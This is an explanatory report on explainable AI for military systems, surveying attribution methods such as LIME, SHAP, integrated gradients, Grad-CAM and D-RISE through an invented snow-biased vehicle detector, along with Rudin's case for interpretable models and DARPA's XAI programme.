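# Explainable AI in military systems: how commercial methods are adopted, specified and tested

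## What explainability means and why armed forces ask for it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a set of methods for showing a person why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Instead of writing the model's rules by hand, engineers supply many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The results are often accurate, but nobody can easily state the rule behind them. Mohan (2022) recounts in *Managing Expectations* that researchers studied explanations for rule-based "expert systems" in the mid-1970s, and that interest revived after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), began to fund the subject. By 2019 Google, Microsoft and IBM each had an explanation toolkit.

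Armed forces want such tools for several reasons. The Swedish Defence Research Agency began work in 2020 with four aims: to help users understand how a system behaves, to let specialists learn tactics from it, to help developers find bugs before deployment, and to follow the rules of war more closely. That year the Indian Navy was concerned about adoption, since senior officers who distrust a tool's recommendations will be slow to use it. These aims can conflict, because a false but convincing explanation would help adoption and damage the rest. The stakes are higher with weapons. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes that uncertainty about how a weapon functions can affect which uses of it are permissible.

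### An invented example: the vehicle detector

Suppose a drone films a road, and software draws a box round each vehicle and labels it "armoured" or "civilian". The label depends on a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means armoured. The developers trained this detector on several thousand drone photographs. Nine in ten of the armoured vehicles stood on snow, because most pictures of them came from a winter exercise, but only one in ten of the civilian vehicles did. Nobody noticed this difference. During training, adjustments that raised the score over white ground reduced errors, so the algorithm kept them. The finished detector relies partly on the vehicle's shape and partly on the snow in the background.

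Ordinary testing can miss this. If testers measure accuracy on photographs held back from the same set, a rule that ignored the vehicle and called everything on snow armoured would still be right nine times in ten. The fault appears only when snow and armour don't occur together, as when a tank on mud scores too low or a farm lorry on a snowy road scores too high. Real classifiers have made similar mistakes. Mohan cites one that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on the training pictures.

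### Why readable numbers do not make a readable system

The detector is a neural network. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, which the network multiplies by other numbers, called weights. It adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and repeats the process through many layers until it reaches a score. Training sets the weights, of which there may be millions. An engineer who has the file can print them all and could in theory rework any score by hand. But no weight is labelled "snow", and the effect of white ground is typically spread over many weights that also affect how the network handles shadows, paint and road surfaces.

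Sheh and Monteath (2018) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that any program can dump the contents of its memory at every instruction, and a network can print all its weights and intermediate results, but for anything beyond a trivial problem the output is "neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that binds the department's AI projects, likewise acknowledges that designers and operators may know well how a network learns and still find it difficult or impossible to explain one decision in human terms. Engineers call such a system opaque, or a black box.

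It is less clear how deep the opacity goes. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes software that is too large for anyone to read from deep networks, which he regards as opaque in principle. The example does not seem to need so strong a claim, because all of the detector's arithmetic is open to inspection. There is no translation of its millions of sums into words like "turret" and "snow", and testing is needed to establish how much of that translation the available methods can supply.

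Some opacity has causes other than the model's arithmetic. *Targeting in the Black Box*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate concealment, by technical illiteracy and by "cognitive mismatch", and expects military AI to have all three. The detector's supplier might keep the training photographs secret, and the commander using it might never have learned what a training set is. Better contract terms could address the secrecy and a training course could address the ignorance, but neither would make the model's weights easier to read. Explanation methods are meant to help with the difficulty of reading the weights.

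### Terms that policies run together

*Explainability* is the degree to which someone can show a person why an AI system gave a particular output. Developers can build an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow its working. For example, anyone reading a short decision tree with the line "if most of the frame is white, answer armoured" could quickly see that it relies on snow. Alternatively, developers can keep the network and add a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Many such methods use *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Drawing these scores over an image produces a *saliency map*, which marks the regions that most affected the output.

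A post hoc explanation can be wrong. Its *fidelity* is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. For example, "The vehicle has a turret" fits every correct detection of a tank on snow but leaves out half of what drove the score, and the user may have no way to tell. This is one reason to be careful with the label "explainable". *AI, Trust, and Teaming* warns that models with explanations can be just as opaque in how they work as models without them.

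*Interpretability* has no settled meaning. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how far a person understands and can use the explanations and information a system provides about itself. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US standards framework now under revision, transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". A UK Ministry of Defence directive treats "understanding" as a combination of transparency and explainability, and later uses "interpretability" for a combination of transparency, explanations and measures of uncertainty. A supplier who promises an interpretable detector could therefore deliver either a decision tree or a network with saliency maps and error estimates, and cite a definition to support either choice.

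Engineers usually use *transparency* to mean the availability of information about a system's inner workings and training data. Diplomats working on arms control use it to mean that governments release information to outsiders. Marijan (2025) traces this second sense in *Through a Glass, Darkly* and finds that armed forces prefer a narrower "internal transparency" towards their own operators. A ministry could therefore call the detector transparent even if other governments could learn nothing about it.

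*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct, from documents, data records and logs, how people built a system and what it did. A list of the training photographs with dates and places would reveal the winter exercise without anyone inspecting the network. Sheh and Monteath give the military example of an autonomous machine that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map may show which part of the image influenced the result, but the people in charge will also want to know how the training data led to the mistake, because that may suggest where else the machine will make it.

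*Predictability* is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs it with understandability, writing that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Either is possible without the other. A crew that has flown the detector for a year may know that it fails during a thaw without knowing why. An engineer who knows about the snow may still be unable to predict the score over a half-melted field.

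### The systems concerned

A submission from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists supply chains, maintenance, drones, cyber security and training among the military uses of AI. The UK Ministry of Defence applies its directive to object recognition in surveillance and intelligence, learning algorithms in command systems and autonomous vehicles, decision support for planning and logistics, and language models in personnel work. The directive excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools whose output carries little risk. It therefore covers a language model used in a personnel system but not one an officer uses to tidy a routine memo. What people need to know about a system also depends on its use. Marijan notes that the main requirements for recruitment software are fairness, privacy and compliance with employment law, whereas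 systems that bear on the use of force must also satisfy international law.

An important difference among AI targeting systems is whether a person reviews the output before a strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes *decision support systems* as tools that flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy movements, or recommend actions. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The vehicle detector could be used in either. If it labels a farm lorry "armoured" in a decision support system, the error causes harm only if someone acts on it. In an autonomous munition, the same error leads directly to an attack, and nobody is there to read an explanation.

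Opacity is more worrying in some military uses than in others. Another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, produced software that outperformed human pilots in several respects in a dogfighting contest. Wood thinks some of the software's decisions are almost certainly opaque, but also that fighter jets in close combat are unlikely to hit the wrong target.

Many autonomous weapons in service use no machine learning. Wood's examples include missiles that home on radar emissions, anti-tank munitions that track heavy vehicles by sound or ground vibration, and close-in guns that judge an incoming object mainly by its speed and heading. Engineers wrote the rules these weapons follow, so no explainability method is needed to recover them. Crews instead need predictability, including a sense of the situations in which the weapon will go wrong. But the International Committee of the Red Cross points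 out in a position paper (ICRC, 2026) that the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

The ICRC agrees that air defences generally run on simple rules, but sees a trend towards more complex AI in weapons. It considers a weapon whose functioning is a black box to be unpredictable, and therefore indiscriminate by nature, whereas Wood holds that a soldier who can reliably foresee a weapon's behaviour may not need to know the reasons for it. The central question is whether experience with a learned system in some conditions is a sound basis for predicting its behaviour in others. The snow example suggests caution, because accurate labels in winter would be poor evidence that the system will be accurate in spring.

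### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Tomsett and colleagues, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, argued that "is it interpretable?" is an incomplete question until someone adds "to whom?". They worked through a military operation to kill or capture a target. Analysts operate the recognition system, a mission commander decides on the strength of what they report, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards. A fuller list for the vehicle detector would look like this:

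| Person | Task | What the person needs to know about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and repair faults | That removing snow from a picture lowers the score, and that the training photographs caused this |
| Tester | Establish where it works | Error rates for each vehicle type on snow, mud, sand and grass |
| Buyer | Accept or refuse the product | Where the photographs came from, and who must pay for new ones |
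| Commander | Decide whether to use it on a mission | Whether it works over this ground in this season |
| Operator | Accept or reject a label, often in seconds | Whether this label rests on the vehicle or on the background |
| Lawyer | Advise on lawful use | Whether it separates military from civilian vehicles in the planned conditions |
| Investigator | Reconstruct a wrong strike | Which version ran, what picture and score it produced, and what the operator saw |

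Only the developer and the operator clearly need an explanation of the network's output. The operator is the service member or analyst who uses the output or supervises the system. For operators, the goal is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability warrants, so that they accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. The well-known failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Whether explanations help with this is disputed, and Wood thinks they help engineers more than operators. According to Tomsett and colleagues, the commander benefits from explanations but seldom from details of the system's internals, and may send questions back through the analyst.

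The tester's row includes an argument against asking for explanations at all. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that performance is what matters, and that thorough testing can establish a system's overall risk even when nobody can explain an individual decision. This is true for the conditions that the tests cover. Testers are supposed to cover the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system was designed to work, but they will measure errors in snow only if someone thinks to include it. A saliency map that highlights the ground instead of the vehicle could prompt the missing test. University of York guidance describes using explanations this way during verification, to find the cause of a model's weaknesses.

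It is unclear whether test figures are enough for a lawyer. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, lists ten questions. The first is whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome can count as "discriminating", meaning that it distinguishes lawful targets from protected people and objects.

Investigators depend on how others set up the system much earlier. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a system must either store its explanations with its decisions or be able to regenerate them exactly. If investigators want to test altered inputs, such as the same lorry on bare tarmac, the system must also respond as it would have at the time of the original decision. That may take a lot of resources for a model that keeps updating itself in use.

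Explanations can also help an enemy avoid detection. An enemy who learned that a detector relied on snow to identify armour could park its vehicles on bare ground. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires its teams to consider security before they share such insights. Where they cannot give full visibility, they must find another way for people to understand the system well enough.

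## How the commercial explanation methods work

A ministry that buys the vehicle detector may receive software that returns only scores, because the supplier keeps the weights secret. The ministry can then use only black-box explanation methods, which send altered inputs to a model and record the scores. White-box methods usually run much faster, but they need the network's weights or the signals between its layers.

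Most of these methods are *local*: they explain one output, such as the label the model gives one lorry. A *global* explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, also distinguishes explanations by the question a user has in mind. A saliency map partly answers "why?", but answering "what if?" requires a different technique.

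### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier that the user can run. To explain one drone picture, the software divides it into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes thousands of copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the detector on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the patches left visible, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The user sees the picture with the most heavily weighted patches highlighted. As a formula, the explanation is

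$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $f$ is the detector, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The weight $\pi_x$ is smaller for copies that are less like $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted sum, over all the copies, of the squared differences between the scores of $f$ and $g$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, in practice by capping the number of patches. LIME therefore gives up some fidelity to keep the explanation short, and the formula does not guarantee that any short explanation will fit well.

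An explanation takes longer to produce when the model is slower to run. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but they needed about ten minutes per picture for one of Google's image networks.

They also ran an experiment similar to the snow example. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and it learned to call any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result is good evidence that LIME can expose this kind of fault to a developer. It is weaker evidence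 that LIME can do so for other people, because the researchers had planted the flaw and the students knew what a misleading correlation was.

Another of their classifiers sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on examples held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy on new web pages was 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for a version trained without many of the misleading words.

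LIME's usual weakness is instability. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of this to the random sampling, because a different set of altered copies can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to such noise but acknowledged two other limits. If the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the case in question, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. And an explanation made of patches can't express some reasons. In their example, a model labels sepia photographs "retro" because of a tint over the whole picture. LIME might miss snow glare that lightens an entire frame for the same reason.

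### SHAP: sharing out the score

LIME's designers chose its weighting by judgement, and another reasonable choice would give other results. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced that choice with a rule from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the average amount that it adds to the result, taken over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are input features and the winnings are the model's score. For feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features,

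$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

where $v(A)$ is the score when only the features in $A$ are present. The bracket holds what feature $i$ adds to the group $A$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes first.

An invented calculation for the vehicle detector shows how this works. The picture contains a gun barrel, tracks and snow, and the detector gives it 0.90. A developer paints the features out in every combination and runs the detector again. With none of them the score is 0.10. With one feature it is 0.40 for the barrel, 0.30 for the tracks and 0.50 for the snow. Barrel and tracks together give 0.60, barrel and snow 0.80, and tracks and snow 0.70. Three features can join in six orders:

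| Order of joining | Barrel adds | Tracks add | Snow adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel, tracks, snow | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Barrel, snow, tracks | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tracks, barrel, snow | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Tracks, snow, barrel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Snow, barrel, tracks | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Snow, tracks, barrel | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.267** | **0.167** | **0.367** |

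Before rounding, the averages add up to 0.80, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Snow accounts for 46% of that rise, more than either part of the vehicle. This would give a developer good reason to photograph tanks on mud and lorries on snow.

A reader can't use the three averages to trace the fault to the winter exercise or to see how the features combine. Suppose the software labels anything that scores 0.50 or more "armoured". The full list of scores shows that snow alone is enough to trigger this label, so the software would apply it to a farm lorry on a snowy road. Someone who had only the averages, and treated them as fixed weights, would add 0.367 for snow to the starting 0.10, get 0.467 and wrongly predict a civilian label.

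Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the score, an absent feature must have a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. The proof assumes that the features and the meaning of "absent" are already defined. For a photograph, someone has to define both. A developer who replaced the snow with grey might get different Shapley values from one who replaced it with mud.

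Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because three features need eight runs of the model and 20 need more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and describes two common ways around it. Kernel SHAP works on any model by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to the Shapley values. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. To reduce computation, Kernel SHAP commonly assumes that features occur independently. In the winter photographs, snow and armour nearly always appeared together, so the estimate would rest partly on combinations that were rare in the detector's training data.

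### Gradient methods

A developer who has the model's weights can use gradients instead of running the model thousands of times. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly, and training software already calculates these rates. The obvious method marks the pixels with the largest gradients, but it fails when the score has levelled off. If a white field has already raised the detector's score as high as snow can, whitening one pixel further doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though snow decided the label.

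Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by measuring gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that contains no information, normally a black picture. It brightens the baseline step by step into the real picture, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

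$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, $x$ is the picture, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. The results add up to the difference between the network's scores for the picture and the baseline, so a developer can check the arithmetic. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

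Sundararajan and colleagues found a design mistake this way in a network that predicted the activity of drug molecules. Atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to the mistake.

The choice of baseline can distort the result. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for a black pixel and largest for a white one. A black gun barrel would therefore get almost no credit, however much it affected the score, while snow would be weighted most heavily. A white baseline would reverse the bias.

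Even methods with strong mathematical foundations can divide credit differently. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the smaller input, whereas Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain conditions, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples, and gives four replacement proofs with different conditions. The original paper also acknowledges that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

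Grad-CAM needs even less computation. It applies to convolutional networks, a common design for images, in which each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A map in a late layer might have high values wherever something like a wheel appears. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) calculate how strongly each point in a map from the last convolutional layer affects the score for "armoured", then average these effects to get the map's weight. They add the weighted maps together, discard negative values and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. This takes one forward run of the network and part of a backward pass.

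The map is coarse. In the networks tested, the last layer's grid was 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. A distant vehicle could fit inside one or two cells, and the map then couldn't separate its turret from the ground beside it. Discarding the negative values also removes evidence against the label, which an operator might want to see.

### Masking methods for classifiers and detectors

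RISE produces a finer map without access to the network's interior. It applies thousands of random masks to a picture, one at a time, each darkening about half of it, and records the network's score for every masked version (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). A pixel's importance is, in effect, the average score over the versions in which it stayed visible (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). The masks start as grids of seven by seven cells, because masking each pixel separately would create too many combinations to sample and tiny changes can produce erratic scores. The software then enlarges each grid, blurs the edges of its cells and shifts it at random.

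One of their examples was a photograph of sheep in which a well-known network had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, possibly because the training pictures included few black sheep.

RISE needs 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network per picture, and its maps can still be noisy. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes the maps as smooth, noise-free and closer to human explanations. But RISE's inventors published several failures in which the background stayed speckled, and warned of noise when objects vary in size. They also gave a reason to be wary of agreement with human explanations. A network may identify a car by the road beneath it, and a correct map would then highlight the road, although a person would point to the car.

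RISE explains a single score for a whole picture, but a detector must also place a box round each object. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method under the name D-RISE:

1. Choose the box and label to explain.
2. Run the detector on several thousand masked versions of the picture.
3. In each result, find the proposed box most similar to the chosen one. The similarity is the overlap of the two boxes multiplied by the agreement between their labels and, where the detector reports it, by its confidence that the box contains any object.
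4. Add up the masks, weighting each by that similarity.

Grad-CAM performed poorly on this task. On YOLOv3, a popular detector, it highlighted every object of a similar kind instead of the one in the chosen box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models (2024)*, an industrial comparison, reports that engineers can adapt LIME and RISE to detectors, but the results explain the label and not the location.

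Users can also apply D-RISE to an object that the detector missed, because they can specify any box. In one picture, the detector missed a backpack, but the map showed that it had responded to the straps. This suggests that the network had learned what a backpack looks like and that the error occurred at a later stage. For a missed tank, the same check could help a developer decide whether to collect more photographs or adjust the software that filters the boxes.

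To test whether D-RISE would reveal a hidden shortcut, the team put a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's and stop sign's box in a training set. The detector trained on it lost about 11% of its precision on unmarked hydrants and 13% on unmarked signs. Moving the dot elsewhere could make the detector report a hydrant in empty background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. Averaging the maps for all hydrants produced a bright spot in the corner, so a developer could in principle notice the problem without knowing which picture to inspect.

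A detector's reliance on snow would probably be harder to spot than its reliance on a dot. A mask either hides the dot or leaves it visible, but a mask that darkens half the frame still leaves plenty of snow in the other half. If the detector needs only some snow, hiding any one patch has little effect, and the map may show a faint haze that is easy to mistake for noise.

On one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, D-RISE with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per picture for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for a slower detector. Faster hardware and parallel processing would shorten these times, but a method that multiplies the computing by thousands suits a test laboratory better than an operator watching live video. A buyer without the detector's weights can still use D-RISE, because it needs only the detector's inputs and outputs.

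### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that different values for certain inputs, with everything else constant, would have produced a different score. For example, a bank customer with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The software searches for an altered input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ but has a score $f(x')$ near a target $y'$. It minimises $\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs, and raises $\lambda$ until the score is near enough to the target. With access to gradients, this is about as easy as an ordinary training step.

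The invented detector scores show what this method adds to Shapley values. For the picture that scored 0.90, removing any one feature leaves the label unchanged. Removing the snow and the barrel lowers the score to 0.30, and removing the snow and the tracks lowers it to 0.40. But removing the barrel and the tracks leaves it at 0.50, so the software still reports armour with no military features left. For a lorry on a snowy road, it is enough to say that the score would have been 0.10 on bare ground.

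A search can also return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first results included values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to those codes, one of the suggested grade averages was negative. A better distance measure removed the worst of these errors.

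Most decisions have many counterfactuals, and each reveals only part of what the model depends on. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, a supplier could truthfully report that removing the barrel and tracks from a picture would change its label, without mentioning that the label also depends on snow.

Photographs are the hardest case for counterfactual explanations. The smallest change that alters an image network's label is often a pattern too faint for a person to see, like those attackers use to fool such networks. This pattern is a true counterfactual, but it explains nothing to an analyst. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. The method works best on tables of meaningful quantities, such as maintenance records or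 loan applications.

### Similar training examples

Another approach is to show the user training examples that the model treats as similar to the current case. Sheh and Monteath count this as a "teaching" explanation because it helps people judge how the model will behave on new cases. The deployed system must include some or all of the training pictures, which a supplier may refuse to provide or a security officer may forbid.

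The main danger is that people misread why the retrieved pictures resemble the new one. If a detector that relies on snow finds a tank on snow and retrieves pictures of five other tanks on snow, an analyst will probably notice the tanks and miss the fault. The fault becomes obvious only when the detector labels a lorry on snow "armoured" and retrieves the same five pictures, since the snow is then all they share with the picture of the lorry.

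Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a type of network that classifies pictures by comparing them with prototypes. These are small parts of the training pictures, such as the typical head or throat of a bird species, which the network selects during training. It compares parts of a new picture with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a label, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, though Rudin reports that they were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. If a vehicle detector built this way had a patch of snow among its prototypes for armour, anyone could find it by looking through them. However, the network would still learn its own measure of similarity, and a person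 might not be able to tell why it treated two patches as alike.

### Interpretable models

Prototype networks are one attempt at an interpretable model, and simpler kinds don't need pictures. A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top. A *scoring system* adds or subtracts a few points for each fact, as doctors do when they estimate a patient's risk. Sheh and Monteath point out that a saliency map identifies the inputs that mattered, whereas a decision tree also shows how the model used them.

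Algorithms learn these models from data by balancing errors against length. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one error in every hundred cases. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but CORELS found it for a Florida criminal justice dataset in under a minute. The resulting list predicts that a released defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences.

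The invented detector's labels for all eight combinations also fit one rule, which labels a vehicle "armoured" if there is snow, or if there are both a barrel and tracks. Any officer who read the rule would object to the snow condition. But at present a neural network would have to find the barrel, tracks and snow among the pixels before the rule could be applied, so the interpretable model would make only the last step readable.

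### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. One of her reasons is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in one case out of ten, the user can't tell which one.

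Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can give a false reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS may not depend on race in any other way. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin compares two maps for one photograph of a dog, one supporting "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

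Many engineers accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to make more mistakes. DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme, but Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In work on electrical failures in New York, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing (2025)* cites a 2023 comparison, also on reoffending, in which interpretable models again did as well as the others.

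Rudin suggests why this might be common. A limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. This argument gives a reason to look for such a model but doesn't prove that one exists for a given task.

The evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, whereas the vehicle detector works on pixels. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition and that nobody has settled what interpretability means there. Selvaraju and colleagues report that an older technique, CAM, required engineers to simplify the end of a network so that its maps could come directly from the calculation. This raised the classification error on a standard test from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM doesn't change the network or its accuracy.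 One comparison from 2016 can't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and the prototype networks suggest that it may not be. Still, a buyer of image software can't assume that a readable version will be as accurate.

Explanations can also be useful even if they are imperfect. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted from the start that a complete explanation would amount to a complete description of the model, and aimed only to be accurate near one case. Rudin discusses a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but concedes that "even an explainable model" would have done so too, which suggests that imperfect explanations can help developers find faults.

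*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI (2025)* summarises a harsher criticism, that post hoc explanations match the model's reasoning only by chance. This seems too strong for RISE or SHAP, whose figures come from the model's responses to altered inputs. Rudin would prefer to call such figures "summaries of predictions", which describes them well. Much of the disagreement disappears if users treat them as measurements of the model's behaviour and not as its reasons. But users may not do so. The critics cite research in which some methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks.

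Explanations may also discourage people from looking for anything better. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* argues that they lend authority to black boxes. Suppliers have a commercial reason to prefer black boxes with explanations, because it is difficult to charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Interpretable models, however, take longer to build and need analysts who know both the subject and the methods, whom many organisations lack.

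One of Rudin's arguments against secret models applies poorly to military use. Companies say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who games a credit score becomes a better borrower. But an enemy who learns that a detector relies on gun barrels, and covers them, has made no improvement that the detector's user would value.

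The argument is therefore strongest for military software that works on maintenance, supply or personnel records, and weakest for target recognition from images. Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. A defence ministry could write the milder rule into a contract without settling the wider dispute, and would then know how much accuracy, if any, it gained by using a black box.

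## What DARPA's explainable AI programme tried and found

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, an assumption that Rudin disputes. The agency wanted to make models more explainable while keeping them accurate. It planned to fund a range of techniques so that later developers could choose their own balance between the two.

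DARPA suggested three routes in its call. The first was to change how deep networks learn so that their internal features would match things people have names for, or to train a second network to describe what the first had done. The second was to build interpretable models, and the examples in the call included a rule-list method that Rudin had helped develop. The third was to explain finished models from outside, as LIME, then a few months old, did.

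### The questions a user might ask

DARPA wanted explanations for end users more than for engineers. Its two examples were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and a test operator deciding how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a set of slides by the programme's manager, David Gunning, lists six questions such users might put to a machine. Three are "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?". The others are about when the system succeeds, when it fails and how to correct an error.

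Most of the methods described so far deal with the first two questions. A saliency map for one picture may show that the vehicle detector relied on snow, but an operator deciding when to trust the detector needs to know how it behaves across many pictures and conditions. DARPA's programme sought this predictability as well as explainability. Under the definition in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), an explainable AI system should explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future.

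### Three parts and two kinds of problem

Work started in May 2017 and ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. Eleven teams from universities and companies each built a model and an interface to explain it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

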